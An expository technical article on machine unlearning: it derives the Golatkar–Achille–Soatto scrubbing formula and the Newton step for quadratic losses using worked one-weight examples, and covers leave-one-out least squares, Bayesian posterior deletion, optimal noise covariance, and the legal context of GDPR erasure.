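# Optimal scrubbing of training data in quadratic models, and what it shows about deep networks

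## Removing the influence of training data from a model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. The direct way is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. Scrubbing is a shortcut that changes the trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model looks as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, gave a formula for such a change and applied a modified version of it to deep neural networks.

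For a quadratic loss, a formula applied to the trained weights can give exactly the weights that retraining without the removed data would have given. This requires that training has converged or followed the smooth path the proof assumes, and that the loss on the remaining data has a single minimum. The proof does not extend to deep networks, whose losses are not quadratic, and the formula is only an approximation for them.

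The theory of unlearning is also incomplete for models other than deep networks. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, most theoretical work on unlearning concerns low-dimensional settings and convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown.

### Why people delete training data, and what retraining costs

The best-known reason to remove the influence of training data from a model is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a model is harder because the row's contribution is spread over many weights. France's data protection authority, CNIL,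 says in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that people can exercise their rights on the model itself unless it counts as anonymous. According to CNIL, an organisation that still holds the training data should consider retraining whenever the burden is not disproportionate. It may collect several requests and retrain periodically, though it has one month to respond, or three in complex cases.

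Regulators have stronger measures when the data was used unlawfully in the first place. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) says that authorities may order the erasure of part of a dataset or, where that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model. Companies sometimes delete whole models. In April 2026 the US firm Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos of users of the dating site OkCupid, together with the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*.

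Data may also be deleted for reasons other than privacy, such as to correct a model that learned from erroneous data (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026). The errors may be accidental, such as wrong labels, or planted by an attacker, in which case the data are "poisoned". Retraining may not fully correct the model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that if the model's owner has found only some of the bad examples, a model retrained without those still learns from the rest. The same paper reports that existing methods degrade rapidly once the owner can identify less than 80% of the manipulated data.

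No developer will retrain a frontier model for every erasure request, because it costs too much. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. Training costs for frontier models are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

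Lawyers disagree about whether a person can demand full retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. One group of scholars argues that Article 17 supports such a demand, because no other current method has a theoretically proven guarantee. CNIL accepts that very high cost may justify a refusal. The scholars' premise is too broad, since a closed-form change to the weights also has a proven guarantee for quadratic losses. The premise is much harder to dispute for large neural networks.

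### Retraining as the standard

The full training set D consists of the forget set D_f, which holds the examples to remove, and the retained set D_r, which holds everything else. Running the same training procedure on D_r alone produces the retrained model.

The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so retraining gives a distribution over possible models. Under Cao and Yang's 2015 standard, a removal succeeds if the resulting model has the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the removed data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call this exact unlearning and consider it rarely attainable for large models. Most work therefore requires only that the distribution be within some tolerance of the retrained one. Certified removal, for instance, bounds how well anyone could tell the two apart.

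Yoon and colleagues also don't want "unlearning" to describe methods that only change a model's outputs. A chatbot has not unlearned a book just because it refuses all questions about it. After unlearning, it should still answer any questions that a model retrained without the book could answer from the remaining data.

Matching a model retrained without the deleted data does not guarantee privacy, which depends on what the released models reveal. Someone who can query the model before and after a deletion may learn a good deal by comparing the answers, even if the deletion was perfect. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) notes that removing some people's data can also weaken the privacy of those who remain. Scrubbing shares these weaknesses because it aims to match retraining.

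### Loss, gradient and curvature

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its examples. In the 2019 set-up, the loss on the full set is the sum of the losses on its two parts, L_D = L_Df + L_Dr. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which those slopes change as the weights change. A denotes the Hessian of the full loss and B that of the retained loss. A quadratic loss is a second-degree polynomial in the weights, so its Hessian is the same everywhere, and the whole argument depends on this property.

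Suppose a model has one weight, w, and is trained to fit three numbers, 1, 2 and 9. Each number y contributes ½(w − y)² to the loss. The full loss is a parabola with curvature A = 3 and its minimum at the mean, so training ends at w = 4. If the 9 must be removed, the retained loss, which covers only 1 and 2, is a flatter parabola with curvature B = 2 and its minimum at w = 1.5.

Retraining from scratch would give w = 1.5, but we can also calculate this value directly from the trained weight, w = 4. The slope of the retained loss at w = 4 is (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) = 5. This loss is a parabola whose slope falls by 2 for each unit that w decreases, so the slope reaches zero at w = 4 − 5/2 = 1.5. The formula of Golatkar and colleagues does the same calculation with matrices in place of single numbers, and it also covers training that stopped before reaching the minimum.

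If the curve is not a parabola, the curvature at w = 4 does not reliably predict the curvature at w = 2, so the jump generally misses the minimum. The size of the error depends on how much the curvature changes along the way. The curve may also have several minima, and retraining could then end in a different one.

### Measuring what the weights still reveal

To say how close a scrubbed model is to a retrained one, Golatkar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions. For distributions p and q it is

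KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ log( p(x) / q(x) ) ],

which is the average, over draws x from p, of the logarithm of how much likelier the draw is under p than under q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters.

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The 2020 conference version by Golatkar and colleagues reports that scrubbing a small logistic regression, a simple classifier, reduced the divergence from 103.16 nats to 0.72 nats, which is little more than one yes-or-no answer can carry.

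If training is deterministic, each distribution is concentrated at a single point, and the divergence is zero if the points coincide and infinite otherwise. This is one reason practical scrubbing procedures add random noise.

But what would an attacker actually look at? Perhaps the model's error on the deleted examples, or its confidence on them, or the time that it takes to relearn them. Golatkar and colleagues call any such computation on the weights a readout function, f(w). Nobody can list every readout that an attacker might try. Fortunately nobody has to, because no readout can show a larger divergence than the weights themselves:

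KL( f(scrubbed weights) ‖ f(reference weights) ) ≤ KL( scrubbed weights ‖ reference weights ).

The proof groups all the weight settings that give the same readout value. Within a group, the attacker sees only the total probability, not how it is divided among the settings. The log-sum inequality implies that replacing the separate probabilities with their total cannot increase that group's contribution to the divergence. Adding up the groups shows that the divergence between the readouts is at most the divergence between the weights. So if the weights have the same distribution as the reference, every readout has the same distribution as it would under the reference, including readouts nobody has thought of yet. A test for whether the forget set was in the training data therefore does no better than chance.

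A companion result limits how much a readout can reveal about the forget set. If the forget set is random and Y is any attribute of it, such as whether it contains a certain person, then the information that a readout gives about Y, in nats, is at most the average divergence. This bound covers only what the model adds to prior knowledge. If the data are photographs of faces, anyone can guess that the deleted photographs showed people with two eyes, and no scrubbing procedure could or should prevent that.

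Protection against every readout is a demanding requirement, perhaps too demanding, because it assumes an attacker who has the weights, knows the full training procedure and can compute anything, including simulating every possible training run. Golatkar and colleagues list this as a drawback and suggest restricting the theory to realistic readouts. Two neural networks can also behave identically with different weights (for example, reordering a layer's units along with their connections does not change the output), so a difference in weights does not always mean that the forget set still affects the model's behaviour. Matching the weight distributions is therefore sufficient to protect against readouts, but not necessary.

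### The zero-divergence definition and the Forgetting Lagrangian

The formal definition uses two functions. The scrubbing function S acts on weights trained on the full set D, and it may use the forget set. The reference function S₀ acts on weights trained on the retained set D_r, and it may not depend on the forget set in any way. Scrubbing is optimal for a readout f if some such S₀ exists with

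KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

S₀ is a certificate that a process with no access to the forget set could have produced the same result. S₀ must not use the forget set, because otherwise S could leave the trained weights untouched while S₀ ignored its input and trained a fresh model on all of D. The divergence would then be zero even though nothing had been removed.

Even with the ban, a useless procedure can satisfy the definition. If S and S₀ both return the same constant whatever weights they receive, their outputs are identical and the divergence is zero, but the model has lost what it learned from the retained data as well as from the forget set. In the one-weight example, setting w to 100 regardless of the data passes the test but gives a retained loss of about 9,700, compared with 0.25 for the retrained weight. This is possible because the definition allows a choice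 of S₀. If S₀ must leave the retrained weights unchanged, a constant S generally fails. The theorem for quadratic losses meets this stricter requirement.

Adding a lot of noise has nearly the same effect as returning a constant. If the trained weight is 4, the retrained weight is 1.5, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each, the divergence between the resulting distributions is 3.125/σ² nats, and the expected retained loss of the noisy trained weight is 6.5 + σ². With σ = 1, the divergence is about 3.1 nats and the loss is 7.5. With σ = 10, the divergence falls to about 0.03 nats, but the loss rises to 106.5.

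The Forgetting Lagrangian puts both concerns into one quantity to minimise:

E[ L_Dr(S(w)) ] + λ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ).

The expected loss on the retained data penalises a useless model, and the divergence penalises leftover information. The number λ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the loss, so a large λ gives more forgetting but lower accuracy. A constant is no longer automatically a solution, because it has a low loss only if it already fits the retained data, and finding such a constant amounts to retraining.

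In the quadratic case, there is no trade-off between retained loss and divergence from the retrained weight, at least once training has converged. Moving the weight from 4 to 1.5 minimises both, bringing the loss to 0.25 and the divergence to zero, so the move is optimal for every value of λ. The trade-off appears when the move misses its target and noise must be added to hide the error. For deep networks, the divergence is also hard to estimate because the distribution of trained weights is so complicated.

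### Three meanings of "optimal"

Researchers use the word "optimal" for three different achievements, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

In the strictest sense, scrubbing is optimal when it gives exactly the same result as retraining without the removed data, so the divergence from the retrained model is zero. The "optimal quadratic scrubbing algorithm" of Golatkar and colleagues is optimal in this sense.

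The same researchers also call a procedure optimal when it strikes the best trade-off within a chosen family. They fix the form of the procedure, for example a given step followed by Gaussian noise, and look for the noise that minimises the Forgetting Lagrangian. A procedure with a different form might do better. The best procedure in the family may also leave a lot of information in the weights, if every member does.

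Statisticians use "optimal" in another sense. They call a procedure minimax optimal if its worst-case error is as small as any procedure could achieve with the same information, often up to a constant factor. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) studies how accurately one can estimate the parameter that training on the remaining data would give, using only the trained model, the forget set and a small sample of the retained set. Because the sample is small, even the best possible procedure may produce a model far from the retrained one.

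## Proof that one step recovers the retrained model when the loss is quadratic

When the loss is quadratic, the weights follow a path with an exact formula, which can be used backward as well as forward. The final weights and the training time therefore determine the initial weights, which in turn determine where training on the retained set would have ended. In Proposition 3, Golatkar and colleagues combine these two calculations into one formula that turns the trained weights into the retrained ones.

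Suppose the earlier one-weight model is trained with the same loss on 1, 2, 3 and 10. The full loss has curvature A = 4 and its minimum at w = 4. The person who supplied the 10 then asks for it to be deleted. The retained loss, which covers 1, 2 and 3, has curvature B = 3 and its minimum at w = 2.

### Running training backward and then forward

Gradient descent moves the weights repeatedly by a small amount against the gradient. As the steps shrink, the path becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys

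dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Write m_A for the weights that minimise the full loss and m_B for those that minimise the retained loss. The gradient of a quadratic loss is its Hessian times the distance from the minimum, so the full loss has gradient A(w − m_A) and the flow equation becomes dw/dt = −A(w − m_A). Its solution from starting weights w₀ is

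w_A(t) = m_A + e^(−At)(w₀ − m_A).

With one weight, e^(−At) is an ordinary exponential. With many weights it is a matrix exponential, which shrinks the distance to the minimum along each eigenvector of A at a rate equal to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Steep directions therefore converge quickly and shallow ones slowly. Training on the retained set from the same start gives

w_B(t) = m_B + e^(−Bt)(w₀ − m_B).

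The scrubbing formula has to turn w_A(t) into w_B(t). Let w stand for the trained weights w_A(t), and define two displacements:

d = w − m_A = A⁻¹∇L_D(w),

d_r = w − m_B = B⁻¹∇L_Dr(w).

The right-hand sides express the displacements in terms of gradients and Hessians at the trained weights, so we can compute the displacements without searching separately for either minimum.

The backward run solves the first path for its starting point. Multiplying w − m_A by e^(At) undoes the shrinking, which gives

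w₀ = m_A + e^(At)d.

The forward run puts this w₀ into the second path:

w_B(t) = m_B + e^(−Bt)(e^(At)d + m_A − m_B).

By the definitions, m_B = w − d_r and m_A − m_B = d_r − d. Substituting both gives the scrubbing function

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt)e^(At)d + e^(−Bt)(d_r − d) − d_r.

So h(w_A(t)) = w_B(t) for every starting point and every training time. If the starting weights are random, the scrubbed and retrained weights are still equal for each draw, so the divergence is zero.

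The proof doesn't depend on the full loss being the sum of the forgotten and retained losses. It holds for any two quadratic losses on the same weights, provided both Hessians are invertible. For example, the same formula would turn a model fitted to these four numbers into a model fitted to four entirely different ones.

### The example, and a wrong sign in print

Suppose training starts at w = 0 and stops early at t = 0.25. The full run reaches 4(1 − e^(−1)) = 2.528, and retraining for the same time reaches 2(1 − e^(−0.75)) = 1.055.

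The formula starts from 2.528. The displacements are d = 2.528 − 4 = −1.472 and d_r = 2.528 − 2 = 0.528. The backward run gives 4 + e × (−1.472) = 0, which is indeed where training began. The terms of h are then

2.528 − 1.889 + 0.945 − 0.528 = 1.055

after rounding, which matches retraining.

The formula printed in the paper gives a different number because the sign of its third term is reversed. Golatkar and colleagues write this term as e^(−Bt)(d − d_r) in both Proposition 3 and their equation 6. The version published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has the same error in both places. In the example, the printed formula gives −0.834, which is lower than the starting weight and every number in the data.

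The last line of the proof in the preprint's appendix has the correct sign. However, the appendix omits the leading "w +" when it restates the proposition, and its flow equations lack their minus signs, although the solutions beneath them are right. None of this affects the theorem. The reversed term fades as training goes on, so it is harmless after convergence but matters when training stops early, as in the logistic regression test, where the authors call the time-dependent formula critical.

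### Long training gives the Newton step

Because d = e^(−At)(w₀ − m_A), the second term of h equals e^(−Bt)(w₀ − m_A). If the retained loss curves upward in every direction, this shrinks to zero as t grows, and so does the third term. What remains is

S(w) = w − d_r = w − B⁻¹∇L_Dr(w),

the Newton step on the retained loss. In the example, the retained gradient at the converged weight of 4 is 6, so the step moves the weight by 6/3 and lands on 2.

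The starting weight makes no difference. Replacing the gradient by B(w − m_B) gives

w − B⁻¹B(w − m_B) = m_B,

whatever w is. From w = 1,000, the retained gradient is 2,994, the step is 998, and the result is again 2. The trained weights contribute nothing to the answer, so on a quadratic loss the Newton step is retraining by another route. For linear regression, it amounts to solving the least-squares equations for the retained data. It replaces a long run of gradient steps with one matrix calculation, and the saving is purely computational.

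Much the same is true of the full formula, which uses the trained weights only to recover w₀. A developer who had saved the starting weights could put them directly into the formula for w_B(t) and ignore the trained model.

After early stopping, the Newton step and retraining give different weights. The step still takes 2.528 to 2, while retraining for the same time gives 1.055. The step nevertheless satisfies the zero-divergence definition, because the reference function S₀ can be the same Newton step, which uses only retained data and also takes 1.055 to 2. The result therefore contains no information about the deleted 10. But S₀ changes the retrained weight, so the step fails the stricter requirement that scrubbing reproduce the retrained model unchanged. An auditor who expected 1.055 could tell that someone had altered the model, but not what the deleted number was.

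*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) gives the Newton step, with no correction for training time, as the optimal forgetting function for linear regression. This is correct if the target is a model fully trained on the retained data.

### Deleting with the forget set alone

The Newton step as written needs the retained data, which the model's owner may no longer have. At the minimum of the full loss, there is a way round this. The full gradient there is zero, so the forgotten and retained gradients cancel: ∇L_Dr(w) = −∇L_Df(w). The Hessians subtract in the same way. If H_f is the Hessian of the forgotten loss, then B = A − H_f. The step becomes

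S(w) = w + (A − H_f)⁻¹∇L_Df(w).

An owner who stored A at the end of training needs only the forget set to calculate everything else. In the example, the stored curvature is 4 and the forgotten point, 10, contributes 1, which leaves 3. The gradient of the forgotten loss at w = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the gradient of the remaining loss is 6, because the two sum to zero at the trained weight. The new weight is 4 − 6/3 = 2.

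In this case, the method is more than a faster way to retrain, because an owner who has discarded the data cannot retrain on it with any amount of computing power.

The shortcut fails if training has not converged, because the full gradient is then not zero. At w = 2.528, the full gradient is −5.886 and the forget-set gradient is −7.472. The step lands on 0.038, which matches neither the retained mean nor the early-stopped retrained weight. Storing the full gradient along with the Hessian fixes the step, since subtracting the forget-set gradient from the full gradient gives the correct retained gradient, 1.585.

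The owner must also be sure that the forget set really was in the training data. Suppose a clerk processes the same deletion request twice. The first request moves the weight from 4 to 2 and the stored curvature from 4 to 3. The second removes the 10 again, as if it were one of the three remaining numbers, and moves the weight to 2 + (2 − 10)/2 = −2. The version that uses the retained gradient avoids this error because it does not use the forget set.

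### Small errors can grow with training time

The early-stopping formula is exact on paper but fragile in use. Suppose the trained weight is off by a small amount δ, perhaps because of rounding or because training used random batches of data. Both displacements change by δ. In one dimension the changes in the first and last terms of h cancel, the third term does not change, and the result is off by

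e^((A−B)t) δ.

The backward run multiplies the error by e^(At), and the forward run shrinks it by a factor of e^(−Bt). Deleting a number removes curvature, so A is larger than B and the error grows overall.

In the example A − B = 1. At t = 0.25 the error grows by a factor of 1.28, which is tolerable. At t = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so a trained weight of 4.01 instead of 4 would produce a scrubbed weight of about 222 rather than 2. The Newton step from 4.01 gives exactly 2.

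Golatkar and colleagues noticed that this term may diverge when real training departs from gradient flow. They replaced e^(−Bt)e^(At) with e^((A−B)t) and capped the eigenvalues of A − B at 1/t, so the factor cannot exceed e (about 2.72). With the cap, the weight of 4.01 at t = 10 becomes 2.03.

When training does follow the flow, the cap introduces a small error, about 0.006 at t = 2, for instance. Merging the two exponentials is a further approximation for models with many weights, because e^(−Bt)e^(At) equals e^((A−B)t) only if A and B commute (AB = BA). The paper reports that the merged form is good enough in practice, and its method adds noise to cover the remaining errors.

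### The leave-one-out formula for least squares

Statisticians used a version of the Newton step long before the term "machine unlearning" existed. It let them calculate how much a fitted line depended on each data point without refitting the line once per point, which was slow.

In least squares, each example has a vector of features x_i and an outcome y_i, and the model predicts x_iᵀw. The feature vectors are the rows of a matrix X. With loss ½Σ(y_i − x_iᵀw)², the full Hessian is A = XᵀX, and removing example i leaves B = A − x_i x_iᵀ. Let e_i = y_i − x_iᵀw be the residual, the part of the outcome that the fitted model misses. The forget-set gradient is −e_i x_i, so the Newton step moves w to w − B⁻¹x_i e_i.

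The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this simple kind:

(A − x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹x_i x_iᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − h_i), where h_i = x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i.

Multiplying by x_i collapses the right-hand side to A⁻¹x_i / (1 − h_i). The fitted weights without example i are therefore

w_(−i) = w − A⁻¹x_i e_i / (1 − h_i).

*Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) derives the leave-one-out estimator in the same way. An owner who has stored A⁻¹ can delete an example with a few matrix–vector products and no new inversion.

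The number h_i is the leverage of the example. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), it measures whether x_i is an outlier among the other feature vectors, and examples with high leverage have more effect on the fit. In the four-number example, every feature is 1, so every leverage is 1/4. The residual of the 10 is 6, so the formula gives 4 − (6/4)/(3/4) = 2.

Dropping the factor 1/(1 − h_i) amounts to using the full Hessian A in place of B. The result is the influence function, a first-order estimate of the effect of removing an example. Here it gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, only three-quarters of the way to the retrained value. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of weights, so their average is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The correction therefore hardly matters with a million examples and ten weights, but it matters a great deal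 when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples, which is why *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) restores the factor.

The same gap appears in an example's own loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) estimates how much worse a model would fit an example if it had never trained on it, which is relevant to how easily an attacker can tell that the example was in the training data. With the loss (y − w)², deleting the 10 raises its loss by 28, from 36 to 64. The paper's formula based on the influence function, 2e²h, gives 18, and its formula based on the Newton step, 2e²h/(1 − h), gives 24. The Newton step gives the exact new weights, so the remaining error of 4 comes from treating the loss as a straight line between the old and new weights. Adding the second-order term, e²h²/(1 − h)², recovers 28.

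The effect of deleting a group is generally not the sum of the effects of deleting each number alone. Suppose the owner deletes both the 3 and the 10. The mean of the remaining numbers is 1.5. Deleting only the 10 lowers the weight by 2, and deleting only the 3 raises it by 0.333, so adding both changes to the original weight of 4 gives 2.333. A joint Newton step has B = 2 and a retained gradient of 5, and it gives 4 − 5/2 = 1.5. Deleting the numbers one at a time also works if the owner updates the weight and the curvature between deletions. The first step gives 2, and the second gives 2 + (2 − 3)/2 = 1.5.

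For least squares at convergence, the step itself was already known before 2019. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) traces related leave-one-out results to Hampel in 1974, Pregibon in 1981, and Cook and Weisberg in 1982. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues added the formula for training that stops early and connected the step to the zero-divergence definition of forgetting.

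### Deletion from a Gaussian posterior

Bayesian statistics reaches the same step from another direction. A Bayesian model keeps a whole probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, instead of a single best setting. Bayes' rule forms it by multiplying a prior distribution by the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data. Deletion reverses the multiplication. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, write it as

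p(w | D_r) ∝ p(w | D) / p(D_f | w),

assuming that the two parts of the data are independent once the weights are known.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian, and division turns into subtraction. Two quantities describe the posterior: its precision matrix P, which is the inverse of the covariance, and a linear term b, with the mean equal to P⁻¹b. If the noise has variance σ² and the forget set has features X_f and outcomes y_f, deletion gives

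P_r = P − X_fᵀX_f / σ²,

b_r = b − X_fᵀy_f / σ².

*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) gives these updates in an appendix, but with σ² where it should have 1/σ².

With noise variance 1 and a flat prior, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 give P = 4 and b = 16, so the mean is 4. Removing the 10 leaves P = 3 and b = 6, so the mean becomes 2, which is the retrained value. The Newton step gives the same result because, with σ² = 1, the precision is the Hessian of the loss, and P_r⁻¹b_r can be rearranged into the Newton step that uses only the forget set. A prior centred on zero with variance 1 adds 1 to the precision, just as a penalty of ½w² adds 1 to the curvature. Removing the 10 then moves the mean from 3.2 to 1.5, again exactly the retrained value.

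Unlike the trained weight alone, the posterior also describes the weight's uncertainty. With the flat prior, deletion raises the variance from 1/4 to 1/3, because three numbers determine a mean less precisely than four. The original posterior's divergence from the retrained posterior is about 6.02 nats. Correcting only the mean reduces this to about 0.02 nats, so nearly all the information about the 10 is in the mean.

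Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) prove in *Coherent Information Deletion* that dividing the posterior by the deleted data's likelihood is the only optimal rule by their measure. They define the loss from a deletion as the information that comes out minus the information that went in, counting the deleted likelihood as negative input. This loss is the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the one given by the division, so it reaches its minimum of zero only at the posterior based on the retained data alone.

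They also extend the rule to posteriors built from a general loss instead of a likelihood. For these, they require that deleting two pieces of data in turn give the same result as deleting both at once. Within a broad family of penalties for moving away from the current posterior, only multiples of the KL divergence meet this requirement. The data must also be removed with the same weight it had when it was added. Removing the 10 at half strength would give P = 3.5 and b = 11, and the mean would move only to 3.14.

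Subtraction makes mistakes easy to see. Rawat and colleagues fitted a Bayesian linear regression to five points and then deleted all five, which returned the posterior to the prior. When they deleted a point that was not in the training data, the result was meaningless. In other cases the precision matrix had a negative eigenvalue, which is impossible for the precision matrix of a probability distribution.

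Approximating the posterior can do similar damage even when the deletion request is genuine. In one of Rawat and colleagues' examples, the prior is not Gaussian, and a Gaussian with precision 1 approximates the posterior after two observations. Each observation contributed a precision of 2, so deleting either one leaves a precision of −1. Dividing the true posterior by the deleted observation's likelihood would have avoided this problem.

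Nguyen and colleagues found that approximating the posterior can make deletion inaccurate even in linear regression. They fitted a cubic curve with four coefficients, for which the exact posterior is Gaussian, but deliberately used an approximation that treats the coefficients as independent. Before deletion, the divergence from the retrained approximation was 0.117 nats. One of their methods, without a safeguard that limits deletion where the approximation is poor, raised it to 266.68. Another, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, lowered it to 0.016. The loss was quadratic in every case, so the error came from ignoring the dependence between coefficients, which the full precision matrix records.

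### What the proof assumes

- Both losses are quadratic in the weights. Squared error qualifies if the model's output is linear in its weights, even if it is curved in its inputs, as a cubic polynomial is. A squared penalty on the weights is also allowed, but it belongs with the retained loss, since retraining would apply it too. The Newton step needs only the retained loss to be quadratic, while the backward run needs the full loss to be quadratic as well.

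- B is invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. Without a penalty, squared error on single-number outcomes breaks this condition whenever there are fewer retained examples than weights.

- The Hessians are exact. If an estimate of B is 10% too high, the step in the example lands on 2.18 instead of 2. Repeating the step with an exact gradient shrinks the error each time, but every repetition needs the retained data again.

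- Training follows gradient flow. Five ordinary gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.05 also amount to t = 0.25, but they take the full model to 2.689 and the retrained one to 1.113. The formula gives 1.262, because it places the start of training at 0.437 instead of 0. For plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, replacing e^(−At) with (I − ηA)^k, where η is the learning rate and k the number of steps, and doing the same for B, makes the result exact again, provided that I − ηA is invertible. Random batches have no such simple repair.

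- Retraining has the same start and the same duration. If retraining began at 1 instead of 0, it would reach 1.528 at t = 0.25, and the formula would still give 1.055. Duration is ambiguous in practice, since the same number of passes through a smaller dataset usually means fewer steps. Training to convergence removes both conditions, because every run on the retained loss then ends at the same minimum.

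## Proof of the best noise to add when the step is inexact

When its assumptions fail, the scrubbing step misses the retrained weights. In the four-number example, it landed on 2.18 instead of 2. Proposition 4 of Golatkar and colleagues gives the Gaussian noise that hides such errors with the least loss of accuracy, under assumptions that real training meets only roughly.

### Why a near miss still needs noise

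The divergence between any two different fixed weights is infinite, so by this measure 2.18 is as bad a substitute for 2 as 1,000 would be. This describes a real attack, because anyone who has the retained numbers and knows the training procedure can calculate 2, and any other value shows that the model did not come from retraining. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, recall an example from earlier work on certified removal, in which a regression coefficient is exactly zero if one observation is absent. An approximate deletion leaves the coefficient tiny but not zero, which reveals that the observation was in the training data.

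Noise helps by making the two sets of possible results overlap. If the owner adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to both 2.18 and 2, the divergence falls from infinity to about 0.17 nats. Tossing a coin and adding or subtracting 0.1 would leave the divergence infinite, because one model would be 2.08 or 2.28 and the other 1.9 or 2.1, with no value in common. *Cactus Mechanisms* (Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that additive noise can keep the divergence bounded for every shift up to a given size only if it has a probability density.

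The retrained model needs noise too, because if it stayed at exactly 2, its divergence from any noisy scrubbed model would still be infinite. The guarantee therefore compares a noisy scrubbed model with a noisy retrained one, which is weaker than the exact match in Proposition 3.

### Comparing runs that share a random seed

Because the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, the distribution of scrubbed weights is a mixture over all seeds, and estimating the divergence between two such mixtures would take a great many training runs. Proposition 2 of Golatkar and colleagues, the local forgetting bound, avoids this by comparing runs one seed at a time:

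KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) ≤ E_ε[ KL( P(S(w) | D, ε) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r, ε) ) ],

where ε is the seed. The right-hand side takes a model trained on everything and then scrubbed, compares it with a model trained on the retained set from the same seed, and averages the result over seeds. The proof applies the log-sum inequality again, this time at each weight setting, to show that mixing the seeds together cannot increase the divergence. The right-hand side is also the exact divergence for an attacker who sees the seed along with the weights.

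The bound can be much too high. Suppose there are two equally likely seeds. Scrubbing gives a weight of 0 with the first seed and 1 with the second, while retraining gives 1 and 0. An attacker who doesn't know the seed sees the same mixture either way, so the true divergence is zero, but with noise of variance 0.1 the bound is 5 nats.

The bound is informative only when training is stable, that is, when removing a few examples while keeping the same seed changes the final weights very little. Long training of a large network may not be stable. Golatkar and colleagues therefore start both runs from the same pre-trained network, which gives the runs less time to diverge, but the bound then doesn't cover the data used in pre-training. In their network experiments, they also calculated the bound from a single seed rather than averaging over seeds.

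With Gaussian noise the bound becomes simple. Let h(w) be the weights after the deterministic step and w′ the retrained weights from the same seed, and add noise with covariance Σ to both. Then the divergence is at most

½ E_ε[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ].

The owner can lower this by bringing h(w) closer to w′, adding more noise in the directions where the two differ, or both.

### Deriving the covariance

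Proposition 4 assumes that the error h(w) − w′ is normally distributed across seeds, with mean zero and covariance Σ_h, and that the retained loss is quadratic near h(w). The goal is to find the Σ that gives the best trade-off.

Noise n changes the retained loss from L(h) to L(h) + ∇L(h)ᵀn + ½nᵀBn. The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last averages to ½ tr(BΣ), where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the same way, the bound on the divergence averages to ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h). The part of the Lagrangian that depends on Σ is therefore

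½ tr(BΣ) + ½ λ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h).

The first term grows with the noise and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives B = λΣ⁻¹Σ_hΣ⁻¹, and multiplying by Σ on both sides gives

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h.

The published proof leaves λ out of the combined Lagrangian, but its final condition is correct.

A zero derivative does not by itself guarantee a minimum. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, settle the matter for a function of exactly this form. They show that it is convex and that the condition has a single positive definite solution, which here is

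Σ = B^(−1/2) (B^(1/2) λΣ_h B^(1/2))^(1/2) B^(−1/2).

This is the matrix geometric mean of B⁻¹ and λΣ_h. Their theorem also implies that the two terms are equal at the minimum, so the best noise increases the retained loss by exactly λ times the remaining divergence.

If the error is equally large in every direction, so that Σ_h = σ_h²I, the solution reduces to

Σ = √(λσ_h²) B^(−1/2).

To draw this noise, the owner multiplies a standard normal vector by the square root of Σ. This is why the published scrubbing formula contains B^(−1/4) and the fourth root of λσ_h².

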